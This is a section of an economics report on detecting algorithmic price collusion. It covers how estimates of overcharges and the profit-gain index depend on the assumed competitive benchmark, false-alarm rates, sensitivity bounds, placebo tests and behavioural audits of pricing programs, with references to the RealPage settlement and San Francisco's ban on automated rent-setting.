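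These changes could eventually provide a better "after" period for estimating what the software did to rents. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) adds that RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and stop training its models on active leases. The summary doesn't mention a ban on training with expired leases. If RealPage's models still train on rents charged during the alleged conspiracy, their recommendations could stay too high for a while, and so could any but-for price based on them.

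## How much does the finding change when the benchmark changes?

Damages, the profit-gain index and the internalisation parameter τ all depend on a chosen or estimated benchmark. In the standard simulated market, the true costs and demand are known, so we can vary the benchmark and see how the finding changes.

### One price, several findings

Suppose both sellers in that market charge 1.70. Each seller's weight in the demand formula is e^((2 − 1.70)/0.25), or 3.32, so each serves 3.32/(3.32 + 3.32 + 1) = 0.435 of customers. With a marginal cost of 1, each earns 0.70 × 0.435 = 0.3042 per period. At the joint-profit price each would earn 0.3375.

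The table compares this outcome with three benchmarks. The third assumes independent learners would have settled at a price of 1.60. That figure is invented, but several of the programs described earlier settle above the one-shot Nash price without coordinating.

| Benchmark | Price | Profit | Profit-gain index | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 1.00 | 0 | 0.3042/0.3375 = 0.90 | 0.70 |
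| One-shot Nash | 1.47 | 0.2229 | 0.0813/0.1146 = 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Independent learners | 1.60 | 0.2725 | 0.0317/0.0650 = 0.49 | 0.10 |

The index falls by less than half from the first row to the last, but the overcharge falls by six-sevenths. A dispute about definitions can therefore have a very large effect on damages even when its effect on the index is modest.

The index also depends on the marginal cost used to calculate the one-shot Nash price. A competing seller with a share of 0.435 would choose a markup of 0.25/(1 − 0.435), or 0.442. If the true marginal cost is 1.258, then 1.70 is the one-shot Nash price and the index is 0.

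The same thing happens to τ, the weight each seller puts on its rival's profit. In this market, with s for each seller's share,

markup = 0.25 / (1 − s − τs).

At a cost of 1 the markup is 0.70, so 1 − s − τs must equal 0.25/0.70, or 0.357. Since s is 0.435, τ is (0.565 − 0.357)/0.435, or about 0.48. If the cost is 1.258 instead, τ is 0.

| Marginal cost | One-shot Nash price | Profit-gain index | τ |
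|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 1.10 | 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1.258 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

In this example the cost estimate matters more than the definition. Few economists would defend price-taking as the benchmark for products that customers can tell apart, so the choice is between the other two definitions. Switching between them changes the index from 0.71 to 0.49, and using a cost of 1.12 instead of 1 has the same effect. A cost of 1.26 removes the finding. An error in the cost is also harder for an outsider to spot than a choice of definition, which the investigator has to state.

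The ranking would change if independent learners settled on higher prices. Baek and colleagues' programs often ended up near the cartel price. If independent learners did the same here, the definition of the benchmark alone could bring the index to 0.

The definition can also matter when nobody disputes the costs. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda simulated two sellers with no costs who take turns choosing among seven prices from 0 to 1. All customers buy from the cheaper seller. When one seller's program remembered its rival's last price and the other's remembered nothing, 742 of 1,000 runs settled at a price of 1/6, where each seller earns 0.069, compared with 0.125 each at the monopoly price.

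Siegieda's benchmark is a cycle of undercutting that is an equilibrium when sellers take turns, and it yields 0.061. The index is about 0.13 against that benchmark, so Siegieda classifies the price, 1/6, as slightly supracompetitive, but it is about 0.56 against price-taking. If the sellers set prices simultaneously, 1/6 would be a one-shot Nash price, because the only lower price on the grid is zero, and the index would be 0.

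### How often would an authority be wrong?

In two hypothetical markets, both sellers charge 1.70 and each serves 43.5 percent of customers. The first market is competitive, with a marginal cost of 1.258. In the second, marginal cost is 1 and the sellers are partly coordinating. An authority that knows demand can distinguish the two markets only by estimating marginal cost.

Suppose its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors, and it flags a market when the index against one-shot Nash exceeds a fixed threshold. The index falls as the estimated cost rises. A threshold of 0.25 therefore means flagging a market when the estimated cost is below 1.201, and a threshold of 0.50 means flagging it when the estimate is below 1.117. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the chance of flagging the competitive market at the lower threshold is

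Φ((1.201 − 1.258)/σ),

and the chance of missing the collusive one is 1 − Φ((1.201 − 1)/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| σ | Competitive market flagged, threshold 0.25 | Collusive market missed, threshold 0.25 | Competitive market flagged, threshold 0.50 | Collusive market missed, threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
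| 0.20 | 39% | 16% | 24% | 28% |

A σ of 0.10 is 8 to 10 percent of the cost, and an estimate that accurate would be good in many industries. At that σ, the higher threshold still flags one in 12 competitive markets and misses one in eight collusive ones.

False alarms become more serious when an authority screens many markets. Suppose it screens 1,000 markets like these, 50 of them collusive, with a σ of 0.10 and the higher threshold. It would correctly flag about 44 collusive markets but also flag about 76 competitive ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged markets would be competitive.

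These rates assume that the one-shot Nash price is the right benchmark. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) argues that econometric tests derived from equilibrium behaviour generally produce too many false positives. The independent learners at 1.60 show how this can happen. With a cost of 1, their index against one-shot Nash is 0.43. Better cost data would not prevent the false positive, because an authority that knew the cost exactly and used a threshold of 0.25 would still flag them every time.

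The table also assumes that errors in cost average out. If the accounts always leave out the same expense, they don't, and the estimate is biased. According to *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022), a conventional 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value 83 percent of the time if the bias is as large as the standard error, and 48 percent of the time if it is twice as large. An investigator could go from the first case to the second by collecting four times as much data, which typically halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged.

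### Reporting a range

An investigator who can't settle on one benchmark can report the range of findings across all plausible ones. If the cost in the example is between 1.00 and 1.20, the overcharge is between 0.05 and 0.23, and the index is between 0.25 and 0.71. The sellers charged more than the one-shot Nash price at every cost in that range, but the largest estimated overcharge is more than four times the smallest. If costs up to 1.30 were plausible, the range of overcharges would include zero. The earlier calculation of which costs could reconcile observed rents with independent pricing also uses bounds.

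Rambachan and Roth developed a way to calculate bounds for difference-in-differences when the two groups might not have moved in parallel without the event under study. The event can't have caused differences between the groups' changes before it happened, so those differences show how far the trends can diverge on their own. The investigator then assumes that the divergence in each period after the event was at most M times the largest one before it.

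In the earlier example of a cartel in one city, the estimated overcharge was 2. If yearly price changes in the two cities never differed by more than 0.50 before the cartel, then with M set to 1, and ignoring sampling error, the overcharge in the first year is between 1.50 and 2.50. In the second year the margin doubles to 1.00 on either side, because the cities' price changes could differ by up to another 0.50.

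Rambachan and Roth applied the method to Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni's study of French restaurants. In July 2009, France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6 to 5.5 percent, and the study compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. With M set to 1, the estimated increase in 2009 profits from the tax cut ranged from 7 to 36 percent, after also allowing for sampling error. The range for the average effect over four years included zero.

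The widening range is a particular problem for estimating damages from long-lived cartels, because a comparison that is informative about the first year may provide very little information about the last.

A range for one uncertain quantity doesn't cover errors elsewhere in the model. *Quantifying harm in the presence of heterogeneous effects of an infringement* (Ball, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a flour cartel that overcharged by €0.10 a kilogram for regular flour and €0.30 for wholemeal. The two sold equally well during the cartel, so the average overcharge was €0.20. Afterwards, regular flour made up 80 percent of sales. A regression that controlled for the type of flour but used a single cartel effect for both types estimated the overcharge at €0.15.

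The prices after the cartel were a perfect benchmark in that simulation, but the estimate still missed a quarter of the damages. Estimating a separate overcharge for each type of flour corrected the error. In a real case, the expert may not know which products or customers to separate.

### How wrong would the benchmark have to be?

An investigator can report the smallest error that would overturn the finding, which economists call the breakdown value, instead of choosing a range in advance. In the example, the finding that prices were above the one-shot Nash level fails if the true cost is 26 percent higher than the estimate of 1. If the cost estimate is right but the definition of the benchmark is in dispute, the finding fails if independent learners would have charged 1.70, which is 15 percent above the one-shot Nash price.

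For the French restaurants, the breakdown value of M for the first-year effect was about 2. The finding that profits rose holds unless restaurants and other firms diverged about twice as much in 2009 as they ever had in the earlier data. Rambachan and Roth point out that 2009 was also a year of severe recession, so a larger divergence than before is plausible.

A breakdown value is useful only if people can judge whether an error of that size is likely. An accountant can investigate, for example, whether the accounts omit a fifth of the true cost. Rambachan and Roth give another example in their analysis of a study of American laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. The original estimate was that the laws reduced women's employment 15 years later. But women's employment had already been falling in the affected states, and when Rambachan and Roth assumed the decline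 would have continued in a straight line, the estimated effect became positive.

The positive effect was fragile too. It was no longer distinguishable from zero if the slope of the trend could change by about 0.01 percentage points per period. Rambachan and Roth equate this to a change in teaching quality of one-fortieth of the usual variation between teachers, which most readers would have trouble ruling out.

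### Placebo tests

An authority can also check how wrong a benchmark might be by applying the whole procedure to markets where nobody coordinated. If it finds collusion there, the benchmark or the test is wrong. Suppose the authority calculates the index for 20 markets known to be competitive and finds values from −0.2 to 0.4. A suspect market with an index of 0.71 would rank first among the 21. If that market were also competitive and otherwise just like the rest, it would rank first by chance about 5 percent of the time.

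Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a placebo version of the forced-deviation test. They filled the score tables of 1,024 pairs of programs with random numbers, so the programs had learned nothing, and then forced a price cut. Prices returned to their earlier level in 70.4 percent of trials, compared with 99.2 percent for trained programs, so training made a return only about 1.4 times as likely. The speed of the return differed more, at about five periods for trained programs and 14 for random ones.

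Random programs are a suitable placebo for a test of punishment, but their prices can't be used to estimate the competitive level. To estimate that, an authority needs real markets where coordination is impossible or very unlikely. The German petrol stations with no local competitor served this purpose, and the pricing software didn't raise their margins. Such markets are hard to find in most industries. Landlords who set their own rents may not be a safe choice, because their markups during the recovery were well below the one-shot Nash benchmark.

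Passing a placebo test can also give false confidence. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019 version) cites simulations based on recent economics papers, in which the usual check for diverging trends missed a steady divergence more than half the time, even when it was large enough to produce the entire estimated effect. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2020) adds that estimates that pass such a check can be more biased than estimates in general. An authority should therefore report how large an error its placebo test could have detected. It can also use the errors found in placebo markets to set the width of its bounds, as the 2019 paper suggests for difference-in-differences.

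### Tests that do not need a competitive price

Some tests avoid this sensitivity to the benchmark because they look at how agents behave instead of how high their prices are. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* proposes one for frozen programs. The authority records what each program would charge after every possible pair of prices, then draws an arrow from each pair to the one that would follow. If the programs compete, most arrows lead directly to the pair of prices where they settle. If they punish price cuts, many routes first pass through the same low-price pair.

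One of the features the test measures is the number of routes that pass through the busiest such point. The test needs no information on demand, costs or even price levels. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, three of these features had correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 with the profit-gain index, ignoring the sign, so each accounts for between a third and 45 percent of the variation in the index.

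The method still depends partly on the competitive benchmark, because the researchers used the index to judge whether the features worked. An authority would also need a cut-off, and choosing one would require examples already classified as competitive or collusive. The test misses programs that respond to a price cut by charging the low price forever. In a small market with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive on the test contained this kind of threat.

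Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, also argue that high profits alone don't establish tacit collusion. They simulated power generators run by learning agents and looked for three signs of it:

- When one generator starts bidding for immediate profit, the others punish it and later relent.
- Prices fall when the agents are retrained with little memory and little concern for future profit.
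- Switching to short-term profit-seeking pays at first but eventually leaves the generator worse off.

None of these signs requires comparing profits with a Nash equilibrium. But to simulate a generator that seeks immediate profit, the researchers had to calculate its best bid from a model of the power network and the generator's true costs. The second sign uses short-sighted agents as the benchmark. Cho and Williams's programs took only the current period into account and still reached cartel prices, so they could be classed as competitive under that criterion.

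The result of a behavioural test can depend just as much on which departure from the usual price the investigator tries. Nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained pairs deterred a one-period price cut, but there was only one pair in 1,024 in which neither program could gain from a better-planned departure. An investigator using the same programs and demand curve could report that deterrence was nearly universal or almost absent. The result also depends on the type of algorithm. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, learned punishments made a one-period cut unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

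The table lists the main assumption that each test makes in place of a competitive price.

| Test | What the investigator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Forcing a price cut | The response is a punishment, and the test covers the departures that matter |
| Strategy graph | Colluding programs eventually return to the high price |
| Calibrated regret | The range of plausible costs is narrow and contains the true cost |
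| Gaps above winning bids | Bidders' beliefs about their rivals are right on average |
| Correlation between bids | The analysis accounts for every lawful influence that the bidders share |
| Prices that rise as more firms adopt the software | Neither costs nor learning errors rise with adoption |

Calibrated regret is the least successful at avoiding dependence on the benchmark, because a seller can pass the audit merely because its cost might be high. Hartline and colleagues suggest combining two legal rules to handle this. Under a per se rule, failing the audit would be unlawful without inquiry into its effects. The authority could then decide which costs are believable under the rule of reason, the American standard that considers a practice in its market context. That second step again requires a judgment about cost, and in the two-seller example, changing the assumed cost was enough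 to reduce the index from 0.71 to 0.

A legislature can avoid the need for a benchmark by banning a practice outright, as San Francisco did in 2024 with automated rent-setting. Enforcing the ban requires proof that a landlord used the software, not an estimate of what the rent would otherwise have been. Hartline and colleagues object that the ban also prohibits software that would make landlords compete harder. To find out whether tenants gained from the ban, the city would still have to estimate what rents would have been without it.
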